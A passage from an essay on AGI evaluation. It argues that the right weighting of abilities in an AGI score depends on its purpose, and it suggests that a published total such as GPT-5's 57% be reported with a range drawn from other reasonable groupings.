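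The right choices for an AGI list likewise depend on what it is for. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs a list of narrow abilities, without weights. A company that wants to know which office jobs a system can do could weight each ability by how much of the working day depends on it, or fit the weights to a record of which systems succeeded at which jobs. People who write AGI into a contract mainly need a rule that neither side can manipulate, and ten equal weights may work well for them, as long as both sides agree on the weights before seeing any scores.

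Hendrycks and his colleagues say their purpose is to measure breadth. That is a good reason not to let mathematics count for half the score, but it doesn't favor ten equally weighted abilities over eight, since both schemes cover a broad range. A stated purpose can rule out many lists and still leave several that serve it equally well. Someone who publishes a total for such a purpose could also publish the totals from the other reasonable groupings. For GPT-5, that would mean reporting 57% with a range of about 47% to 65%.
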